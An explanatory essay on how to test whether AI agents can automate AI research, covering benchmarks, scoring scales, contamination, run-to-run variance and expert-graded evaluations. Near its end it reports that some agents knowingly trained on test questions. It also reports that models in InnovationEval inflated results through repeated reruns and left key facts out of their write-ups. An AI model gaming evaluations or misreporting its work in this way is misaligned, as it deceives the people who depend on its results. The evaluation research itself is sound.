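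Testers can also sample the tasks that hold research up. Suppose a training run crashes at midnight and nobody notices until eight. The repair takes an engineer twenty minutes, but thousands of chips have stood idle for eight hours. This task would get almost no weight in a sample based on working hours, but a lot in one based on delays. Delays are harder to record than working hours, however, and the tasks that cause them change. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and limit progress more.

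Choosing tasks that are easy to grade takes the least effort, but it distorts the result most, because it favours the work that models do best. Some test builders deliberately choose tasks that are harder to grade. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an early-stage project, used Owen's interviews to divide research into engineering and non-engineering work, and focused on the non-engineering work.

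A sensible compromise is to choose most of the tests in proportion to the hours researchers spend on each kind of task, and to add a separate group of short tasks with large consequences, such as choosing which experiment to scale up. The lab should report the two scores separately, because good coding could hide bad decisions in an average. The lab can still build the tests that are easiest to grade first, as long as it counts the hard-to-grade tasks as part of the job.

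### How much of the job a score covers

Suppose a lab's test suite covers the kinds of task that fill 60% of its researchers' hours. The lab weights each test by the hours it represents, and a model passes 80% of the suite:

0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

The result is evidence of the model's ability on tasks that fill at most 48% of the hours. The model failed tests that represent another 12%, and the suite did not cover the remaining 40%. The model may be good at some of the untested work, but its score is not evidence of that.

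The 48% saving in hours is probably a ceiling, because real tasks may be messier than the tests and people have to check the model's work. If checking takes a quarter of the time the tasks used to take, the saving falls to 36%.

How the tests are weighted also matters. Suppose eight of ten tests are based on one-hour tasks and two on sixteen-hour tasks. A model that passes only the eight short ones has passed 80% of the tests, but they represent just 8 of the 40 hours of work. With the same 60% coverage, its score would be evidence about 12% of the researchers' time, instead of the 48% that comes from counting every test equally.

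"Passes 80%" must also mean that the model finishes 80% of the work to an acceptable standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Partial work like this can still help, but multiplying 65% by the hours the tasks cover would greatly exaggerate how much work the models could take over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard for employees.

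A test's name can also make its coverage look wider than it is. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) observe in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a label such as "software engineering" covers many activities that a benchmark may never test. They want test builders to state which activity they mean, how the task approximates it and what they have left out. One task can also involve several activities. To fix a failed training run, an agent must read logs, find the fault, change the code and restart the run, so a failure does not by itself show which of these it cannot do.

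### Why hours are a poor measure of importance

Hours are a reasonable measure of workload, but a short task can determine whether all the others were worth doing. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a small project of about 80 hours in which AI agents wrote multiple-choice exam questions under a researcher's direction. Building and operating the software took 52.5% of the time. Framing the research, which included choosing the hypothesis and deciding what would count as success, took only 10%. A test suite could omit framing entirely and still cover 90% of the project's hours.

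Time records also miss some of the work. Chan and colleagues point out that software cannot record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem away from the office, or measure how tiring it is to review an agent's output for an hour. Both gaps probably lead a lab to undercount judgment, since researchers can form a hypothesis away from their desks but rarely debug a training run there.

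Automation also changes how many hours researchers spend on each kind of task. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and a model passes every coding test and fails all the others. Weighted by hours, the model scores 50%. Once the researcher starts using the model, coding takes only 5 hours, so the same work takes 25 hours and coding makes up 20% of it. If the lab then updates its weights, the model's score drops to 20% because the model reduced the time spent on coding.

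To avoid this, a lab can keep the task weights from a fixed starting date, or estimate how long each task would take without AI. But old weights leave out new work, such as reviewing what agents have done. They are better for measuring how far automation has come, while new weights are better for finding out what researchers still need help with.

### Real past tasks or constructed ones

Tests based on real past tasks include the gaps in context and awkward details that make research hard, but they also reflect whoever picked the tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes Anson Ho's first attempt to automate his job there. He chose three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, but his selection leaned heavily towards his own work.

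Turning real work into a graded test can also filter out the hardest parts. *AI #172* quotes Dawn Song's announcement of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which every task is adapted from a project that a human expert completed, so that graders can score it objectively. Completed projects with checkable results are convenient sources of tests, but they leave out the many research projects that are abandoned, including some where stopping early was the best decision anyone made. A lab could keep such decisions in its sample by drawing at random from its records of all projects, including the failures.

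Constructed tasks give the test builder more control. To test monitoring, an engineer could take a healthy training run, introduce a fault at a known moment, and measure how soon an agent notices and how often it raises a false alarm. A lab may have seen a serious fault only three times, but it can construct a hundred versions of it. It can also be sure that no model has seen these versions in training, whereas a model may have seen tasks from public sources.

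Constructed problems risk being cleaner than real ones. The researchers in Owen's interviews stressed that tests of debugging should use errors from real work. One sceptic objected that the sample bug produced an error message, and said that help with bugs that silently produce wrong numbers would be far more useful. Real tasks are therefore the better default, and constructed ones are most useful for faults that are serious but rare.

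### How often to redraw the list

The mix of work that OpenAI's agents did changed noticeably in eight months, so a task list that a lab reviews only once every few years will be out of date. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to notice new tasks. Staff at O\*NET, the US job database, collect written suggestions from workers and experts on each occupation and use them to decide what to add. A lab could ask its researchers every few months which of their tasks are missing from its list.

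Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their suite because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what models still can't do, but it makes the average score a poor record of progress. If a model passes six of ten tasks and the lab removes two of those six, its score falls from 60% to 50% although the model has not changed.

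A lab can avoid this by keeping a core of tasks that never changes and redrawing the rest every few months. Each time, it should also run an older model on the new tasks. If the older model's score drops by ten points, the new tasks are harder, and the lab can allow for this when comparing the latest model with earlier ones.

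## Building and scoring tasks that can be checked automatically

A research task like "make training faster" is too vague to test until someone supplies the code to speed up, decides how to measure the gain, and makes sure an agent can't win by training a worse model in less time. In November 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, which did this for seven research engineering tasks and compared agents with experts who attempted the same tasks. Later benchmarks reuse most of its components.

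### One task, piece by piece

One of the seven tasks gives the agent a working but slow program that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The agent has to make the program faster without changing the model it produces.

The starting code has to run before the agent changes it, because otherwise a low score might only mean that a software library was missing. The instructions also have to state which changes are allowed. For example, the agent may load the data more efficiently but may not train on fewer examples.

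The metric here is running time. An empty program would win on running time alone, so the scoring program also compares the resulting model with the one the original code produces. Most metrics need a second condition like this.

The test builder then limits time and computing power, because otherwise a score would partly measure how much money someone spent. METR gave each expert eight hours and a machine with Nvidia's H100 chips, which are common in AI research.

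A timing task needs little secrecy, since the agent can do the timing itself, but a prediction task should be scored on examples the agent has never seen. If an agent tries 100 versions of a classifier and submits whichever does best on 500 visible examples, some of that version's lead will be luck. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, tried two automated search methods that got feedback from only two of three test settings. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, but scores on the hidden one fell.

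Finally, the tasks need a human baseline, because a threefold speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person can do in a day. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts at its seven tasks. The experts improved on the starting code in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat METR's own reference solution in 24%.

RE-Bench scores the starting code as 0 and the reference solution as 1. For running times it uses logarithms, so that each halving of the time earns the same credit:

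score = log(start / agent) / log(start / reference)

Suppose the original program takes 16 minutes and the reference takes 4. An agent that cuts the time to 8 minutes scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and one that cuts it to 2 minutes scores 1.5. On a linear scale in minutes, they would score 0.67 and 1.17, with less credit for each later halving even though later halvings are usually harder.

### People and agents at 2, 8 and 32 hours

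*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), published a month before RE-Bench, got a human baseline without hiring anyone. It turned 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, into tests for agents, and used Kaggle's public leaderboards to compare the agents with thousands of people. The best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. But Kaggle contestants choose their own hours and computers, so a medal doesn't show what a person could do within the agent's limits.

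METR's experts did work within set limits, and how they compared with the agents depended heavily on time. When both sides had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The 32-hour figure for people is the best result from several eight-hour attempts, and for agents it is the best from many shorter ones. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than people, so they made the easy gains early, but extra time helped them less than it helped people. The two-hour figure probably overstates the agents' ability relative to the experts', because the experts had eight hours and could spend the first one reading the code.

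The models behind those agents, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, are now two years old, and the ratios are out of date. On Anthropic's similar speed-up test, Mythos Preview has since far exceeded what a skilled person can do in a working day. But saying that a model is "better than human experts" still means little without a time limit.

### What later benchmarks add

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic scoring makes a test objective, repeatable and cheap to run many times. But it only works where people can define success in advance. Within that limit, test builders have since made the tasks larger, stricter and closer to what labs do.

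*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests post-training, the stage that turns base models into useful assistants, without giving the agent any starting code. The agent receives a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, along with a target benchmark, internet access, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It has to find its own data, write its own training code and submit a better model. The human baseline for each base model is the official assistant that its developer released.

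That comparison is unfair to both sides. The developers used thousands of chip-hours, but they had to make a model that was good at many tasks, while the agent can train for a single test. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models this way and got it to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Much of the early progress on PostTrainBench is also less impressive than it looks. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. They average 7.5% when they see only the question and 18.1% when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The best agent in March 2026, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, only about five points more than base models get with examples.

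Newer models have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 4.5% to 36.5%, which is 79% of the way to the official assistant's 44.8%. In March, the best agent had gotten 36% of the way, averaged over all four base models. Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the other three, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

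An agent can do well at post-training by using standard methods carefully. Lyu and colleagues designed MLS-Bench to test whether agents can invent new methods. Each of its 140 tasks lets the agent change only one component, such as the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model during training. The agent can't win by training for longer or, where the component is part of the model, by making the model much larger. When Lyu and colleagues removed the size limit, some agents beat the best human methods just by submitting larger models.

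A narrow task could also be unfair if the part the agent may edit is too small to implement a good idea. Lyu and colleagues therefore rebuilt each established method within the same limits, and revised the task if the rebuilt version did not reproduce the published performance. Agents also had to show that their method worked in at least three settings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0 on average, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods, although it outscored them in optimisation and robotics. Human experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined methods they had seen.

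In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took their human baseline from published papers. They used a language model to filter 1,387 well-regarded papers from 2025 down to 90, then chose five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the new method and kept the data, the older methods and the scoring program. To check their work, they put the method back and confirmed that it reproduced the paper's results. An agent running GPT-5 improved on the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs. A run of the same agent also beat the method removed from one paper's code, so the agent could do excellent work, but not reliably.

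*FrontierCS 2* (2026) applies the same idea to 48 computer science papers. Agents get five hours and no internet access, and pass a task if they beat the authors' deleted code. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28, two Gemini 4 models passed 26 each and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. GPT-5 did far worse on ResearchGym. Some of that gap is due to the different papers, but much of it is probably due to better models.

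*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of searching for improvements instead of comparing models. Its six agents all use GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same budget of 100 experiments on each of 18 tasks. They differ only in how they decide what to try next. One agent, which keeps a change if it helps and discards it otherwise, scored almost the same as The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas and keeps a journal.

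In all these benchmarks the agent knows which number it has to improve. FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, instead gives agents a research problem and 12 hours, and they have to devise their own measures of progress before a hidden evaluation scores the result. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a news report, none of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 problems. FrontierML is closer to real research than a test with a visible score, although its makers still had to decide beforehand what a good result would be.

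*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building whole systems. Its six tasks range from training a language model from scratch to managing a cluster of chips that serves 28 models. In one task, the agent has 12 hours to write software that serves a 320-billion-parameter model to users. The agent's score is the simulated income per chip-hour, so faster service earns more, but the model must keep at least 95% of its accuracy on a mathematics test that the agent doesn't know about. The human baselines are mature systems and published training recipes, run on the same hardware.

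### Where models stand now

| Benchmark | Newest result | Human mark | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 36.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 (one base model) | 44.8 | *TrainExplorer* |
| MLS-Bench | 36.0, Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | 42.6 | Lyu and colleagues |
| ResearchGym | Improved on older methods in 1 of 15 runs, GPT-5, 2026 | The withheld method | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
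| FML-bench | 0.193, The AI Scientist v2 with GPT-5.4, 2026 | None | Zou and colleagues |
| FrontierCS 2 | 28 of 48 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, December 2026 | The authors' code | Faisal |
| FrontierML | 0.523, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | None given | Radar Digital |
| Singularity-Bench | 1.25, Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Matched or beaten on all six tasks | Zhou and colleagues |

The results for MLS-Bench, ResearchGym and FML-bench come from models that newer ones have surpassed, so these results are poor evidence of what agents can't do now.

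The most striking result is from Singularity-Bench, where Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on every task, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60 on the same index. Zhou and colleagues take a result like this as evidence that an agent could replace the human-built system at that layer. This seems too strong, because SGLang, the human baseline for the serving task, has to work for many models and kinds of traffic, while the agent's software only had to handle one of each. It is still remarkable that an agent can write such software in 12 hours from little more than a naive example.

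Meta's Mini-Frontier-Lab benchmark, released on 6 December, gives nearly the opposite impression. It divides the work of an AI lab into 29 tasks, from training a model from scratch to serving a finished assistant. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, cleared the human-expert bar on only 3.4% of its attempts. Singularity-Bench tested a model from the same company on much the same range of work. The gap between the two results is too large for the difference between the models to explain, so most of it probably comes from the choice of tasks and how high each group set its human bar. A claim that agents have "reached human level" at AI research is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which humans they were compared with and on what tasks.

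### Putting unlike results on one scale

A benchmark may include one task scored by accuracy, another by error and a third by time in seconds. To average the results, the test builder has to convert them to a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the ranking.

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, faced this problem with 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers. Their agents beat the best published human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. Their score for an agent on a task, which Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, write out in full, is

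score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(best known) − φ(worst))

where φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − optimum|. Here "worst" is the lowest result of any agent, "best known" is the best published result when the benchmark came out, and "optimum" is the best result possible in theory. The function φ grows as the distance to the optimum shrinks.

Take a task where the optimum is an accuracy of 1, the worst agent got 0.50, the best known result is 0.90 and a new agent gets 0.80:

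- φ(0.50) = −log₁₀ 0.50 = 0.301
- φ(0.90) = −log₁₀ 0.10 = 1.000
- φ(0.80) = −log₁₀ 0.20 = 0.699

The agent's score is (0.699 − 0.301) / (1.000 − 0.301) = 0.57. A linear scale would give it (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75.

The logarithm gives equal credit each time an agent halves the remaining error, so going from 0.80 to 0.90 earns as much as going from 0.90 to 0.95, or from 0.98 to 0.99. This makes sense if the last errors are the hardest to remove, as they often are in machine learning. But luck counts for more near the top, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 on a test with 500 questions takes only five more correct answers.

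If an agent reaches the optimum exactly, the distance is zero and the score is infinite. *AIRA_2* (2026), which tests a newer agent on AIRS-Bench, includes one such run, with perfect accuracy on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. It notes that infinite scores usually come from unfair solutions.

The scale also depends on the other agents. If someone adds a very weak agent that gets 0.20 on the example task, that becomes the new worst result, and the first agent's score rises from 0.57 to 0.67 although its accuracy is still 0.80. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same worst result.

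Other benchmarks use other scales. This is how the same accuracy of 0.80 would come out on each, if 0.50 is also the result of the starting code and of the weakest human method:

| Scale | Agent | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from worst to best known | 0.75 | 1 |
| AIRS-Bench | 0.57 | 1 |
| ResearchGym | 0.89 | 1 |
| MLS-Bench | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| FML-bench | 0.30 | 0.40 |

ResearchGym uses the simplest scale, dividing the agent's result by the human one. This is generous, because if the starting code scores 0.50 and the human solution 0.90, an agent that changes nothing gets 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56. FML-bench divides the improvement over the starting code by the full range of the metric, so even an excellent agent may get a low score.

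MLS-Bench gives the weakest human method a score of 0, the strongest 0.5 and a perfect result 1. This leaves the top half of the scale for agents that do better than the strongest human method. For a metric with a known optimum, Lyu and colleagues calculate how much of the distance from the weakest method to the optimum the agent has covered, then raise that fraction to a power chosen so that the strongest human method scores exactly 0.5. In the example, the agent has covered 0.6 of the distance and the power is about 3.1, so the agent scores 0.20.

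After scaling the results, the test builder has to combine them. MLS-Bench uses the geometric mean across a task's settings, so that an agent can't make up for failing in one setting by excelling in another. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 gets 0.23, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.35. PostTrainBench gives more weight to tests on which the official assistants gained less over their base models, so a point on a hard mathematics contest counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

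The best scale depends on what a lab wants to know. To test whether agents can outperform the best existing methods, it should probably use a logarithmic scale. To measure how much routine improvement agents can deliver, a linear scale is easier to interpret. The lab should publish the raw results in both cases.

### Solutions the model has already seen

A good score is weak evidence of research skill if the model learned the answer in training. This contamination is a serious risk for tests built from public competitions and papers, because models train on much of the internet.

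Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 because they were probably published after the training cutoffs of the models being tested. Later models may have trained on the papers and their code, so this protection is temporary. Several of these benchmarks cut off internet access, which stops an agent from looking up the solution but doesn't help if the solution was in the model's training data.

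MLS-Bench has a more durable defence against remembered methods. It gives the agent the code of the strongest human methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, and the agent has to beat them. Remembering one of these methods therefore doesn't help, although the agent might still remember a better one that came out later.

Agents can also contaminate a test while they work on it. PostTrainBench forbids them to train on the target benchmark's test questions, but the rule is hard to follow. One of the benchmarks is available online with a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. Another agent used a public collection of programming exercises, some of which were derived from test problems. Rank and colleagues have a language model inspect each run for violations, and a run that fails gets the untrained model's score. Some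 agents copied test questions knowingly, which is reward hacking and harder to prevent.

### Unequal budgets and different scaffolds

Two agents with the same time limit may use very different amounts of computing power. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's best run on each task scored 0.790 on average, and GPT-5.5's scored 0.772. But Opus cost about $90 per task and GPT-5.5 about $17, so a lab could run GPT-5.5 five times for the price of one Opus run. The better choice depends on whether the lab is short of money or time.

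The length of the test can also change the ranking. Bespoke Labs runs agents for 24 hours on the 29 tasks of its AutoResearchExam benchmark and measures how quickly they improve a hidden score. It finds that the ranking of models depends on how much time they are given, as did the ranking of people and agents in RE-Bench. Longer time limits don't help every agent. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five of its ten hours, and many agents quit early.

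The scaffold also affects a model's score. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. The second score alone would have made the model seem barely able to do post-training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's scaffold and OpenCode. Using the same scaffold for every model can therefore be unfair, because it may suit some models better than others.

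Scores can also rise when only the scaffold improves. Foster and colleagues kept the underlying model the same but gave an existing agent a new step, in which a language model compares 15 possible experiments and picks the most promising one to run. This raised the average AIRS-Bench score from 0.684 to 0.711, and the score rose to 0.729 when the agent could try small pilot experiments first. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several similar projects that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents a more structured way to work.

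A lab choosing an agent for immediate use should test each model in its best available scaffold, since that is how the lab will use it. To find out why one agent beats another, a researcher needs a benchmark like FML-bench, which keeps everything except the search strategy the same.

### Differences smaller than the variation between runs

An agent rarely gets the same result twice on the same task. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling over three runs, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, because it nearly solved the problem in some runs and barely started in others.

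Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Claude Opus 4.6 led PostTrainBench in March with 23.2%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6%. The standard deviations between runs were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and each agent had three runs. The standard error of the difference is therefore roughly

√(1.8²/3 + 1.1²/3) ≈ 1.2 points

The lead of 1.6 points is only 1.3 times as large, so it could easily be due to chance. The same data leave little doubt that Opus 4.6 is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 9.9%, even though Sonnet had only one run.

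The top two of the original six agents on FML-bench scored too closely to be ranked reliably. The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.193 and the simple agent that keeps whatever helps scored 0.192, but each had three runs per task, far too few to detect a difference of 0.001. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) adds another agent, which scores higher than the original six, but reports that the margins between the leading agents are small compared with the standard error. It is reasonable to conclude that The AI Scientist v2 has no clear advantage over the simple agent, but not that either is the best.

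Broader conclusions can be just as fragile. The first edition of *FML-bench* (2025), which had only eight tasks, suggested that agents do better when they explore a wide range of ideas. The 2026 edition, with 18 tasks and different agents, found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final score. Agents that improved early and moved far from the starting code in a consistent direction tended to do better.

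More runs are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. The study by Li and colleagues cost about $100,000 in model use, and its main comparison still had only three runs for each model on each task. Their results suggest that reporting average and best scores separately would be a cheaper improvement. The strongest and weakest of their seven models were 0.237 apart on average but only 0.122 apart when each model's best run counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not in every run.

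Whether an agent's best score or its average matters more depends on how the lab will use the agent. If a program can check the results with little time and compute, as when the task is to speed up a training script, the lab can run the agent several times and keep the best version. If each attempt takes a week on expensive chips, the lab will get only one and should choose the agent with the better average.

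## Testing research that has no automatic check

A lab can keep the best of several runs only if it can tell which is best. A timer is enough to rank attempts at making a training script faster, but no program can rank explanations of why a model behaves oddly, and an expert may need days to do it.

Suppose an agent tests the filter for near-duplicate texts and finds no gain. If it is working towards a fixed metric, it tries something else and checks whether the score improves. A researcher has to work out what the result means. The filter may be useless, the two models may be too small to show its effect, or the test may not measure what the filter improves. The researcher then has to decide whether to run a better experiment or drop the idea. Someone also had to decide that duplicates were worth studying. A benchmark's designer makes most of these decisions in advance, by choosing the question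 and what counts as evidence, so the agent's score is little evidence of whether it could have made them.

Bad judgments about evidence are easy to miss. Suppose the filter really does raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the two models on 100 separate questions each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 6 points

so about one time in five, the filter will seem to do nothing or to do harm. An agent that drops the idea at that point has followed the number and made a mistake. With 10,000 questions per model, this would almost never happen.

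### Blind peer review

One way to test an agent on such work is to submit its papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. The team behind the agent The AI Scientist v2 sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported a greater success with its system Zochi, which had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research. People had helped to prepare that manuscript and to answer the reviewers.

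Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that acceptances like these are good evidence of research ability. Conferences get so many submissions that reviewers often lack expertise in the subject, and even good reviewers don't check every detail. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another major conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. For example, if each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree on 24, then each rejects 12 of the 24 papers the other accepts.

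Unreported failures are an even bigger problem, because agents can write papers cheaply. Suppose each of an agent's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance and its developer submits 20. The chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the developer announces only the accepted papers, the agent looks far better than it is. The AI Scientist's result is more informative because we know that two other papers fell short. But one success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%.

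Developers could fix the reporting problem by registering every submission in advance. The noise in reviewers' decisions is harder to fix, because averaging it out takes many submissions, and reviewers already have too many.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues propose a different method they call a shadow evaluation. They find researchers with a good paper that isn't public yet, give its main question to an agent, and ask the researchers to grade the agent's paper as if for a top conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

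They tried this with two papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPU time, and internet access. It could check its spending and the time, delegate work to subagents, and get reviews of its drafts from AI tools. The limit was originally five days, but the team added a sixth because both agents handed in papers that their own AI reviewer had rated "weak reject".

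The authors rejected both papers. The personas paper got 2 out of 6 and the data-shift paper got 1, the lowest possible grade. The graders criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered. They liked the literature reviews and the agents' initial hypotheses, which resembled the graders' own early ideas. The agents also produced a few minor findings of interest. One was that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

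After reading the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. One tried a few signals inside the model, found none that detected the change in the data, and concluded that no such signal existed.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later named, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments.
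- They didn't start over when an approach failed. The data-shift agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
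- They lost track of their instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

The agents habitually tested their most ambitious idea first, which made the early mistakes worse. They rejected that idea on weak evidence and moved on to a safer one, so they tended to end up with their least interesting idea. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The task may have encouraged some of this, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

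The engineering went much better. The agents repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except a bug in OpenClaw itself. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators' predictions about the papers' quality were more accurate. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

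#### A second model

A poor scaffold could have caused these failures. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the data-shift run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

Most of the failures recurred. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also misjudged its budget, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, whereas the first agents had worked almost entirely with artificial changes. The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, although the team spent less effort adapting Codex to the task.

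#### Graders who know the author

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have marked down an approach for differing from theirs. They were also coauthors of the study, whose core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

These biases probably don't explain the result. A grader's taste doesn't affect a paper's length or whether its main text has figures, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text. AI reviewers with no competing paper to defend raised many of the same objections. But the biases could matter a great deal once agents write borderline papers.

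In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about the study, two members of the core team say they would like future evaluations to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect the opposite result. Blinding the graders would help too. A lab could give the same question to an agent and to a researcher who had not worked on it, and have a third person grade both papers without knowing who wrote which. The comparison would provide the human baseline that the study lacks. The original authors spent much longer than six days on their papers, and a good researcher new to the question might also have failed to write a NeurIPS paper in six days.

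### Rediscovering a known method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval needs no expert to grade a paper, because the agent has to match an improvement that people have already achieved. In the first version, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the agent has to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one. The testers compare the agent's improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that the model has never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

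In this test, a program can measure how good the trained model is, but the work is open-ended because the agent has to think of a method, implement it, interpret the results and decide when to give up. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. Comparing final scores favors a slower method because it gets more time to train. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not help.

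Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, the best of which can look like an improvement through luck alone, and their logs show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye point out that people would therefore have to check all of such a model's research, which reduces the time the model saves.

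By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that agents in the shadow evaluations hid or misrepresented results, and even saw them drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The most likely reason is that InnovationEval gave the model a score to raise. A visible score may make agents less honest than having to persuade an expert does, but two studies with different tasks and scaffolds can't establish that.

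#### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was preparing its results, companies released new models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. These models' results could not show whether they could invent the method themselves, but Epoch AI tested them to see whether knowing the method was enough to succeed at the task.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up omitted this, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

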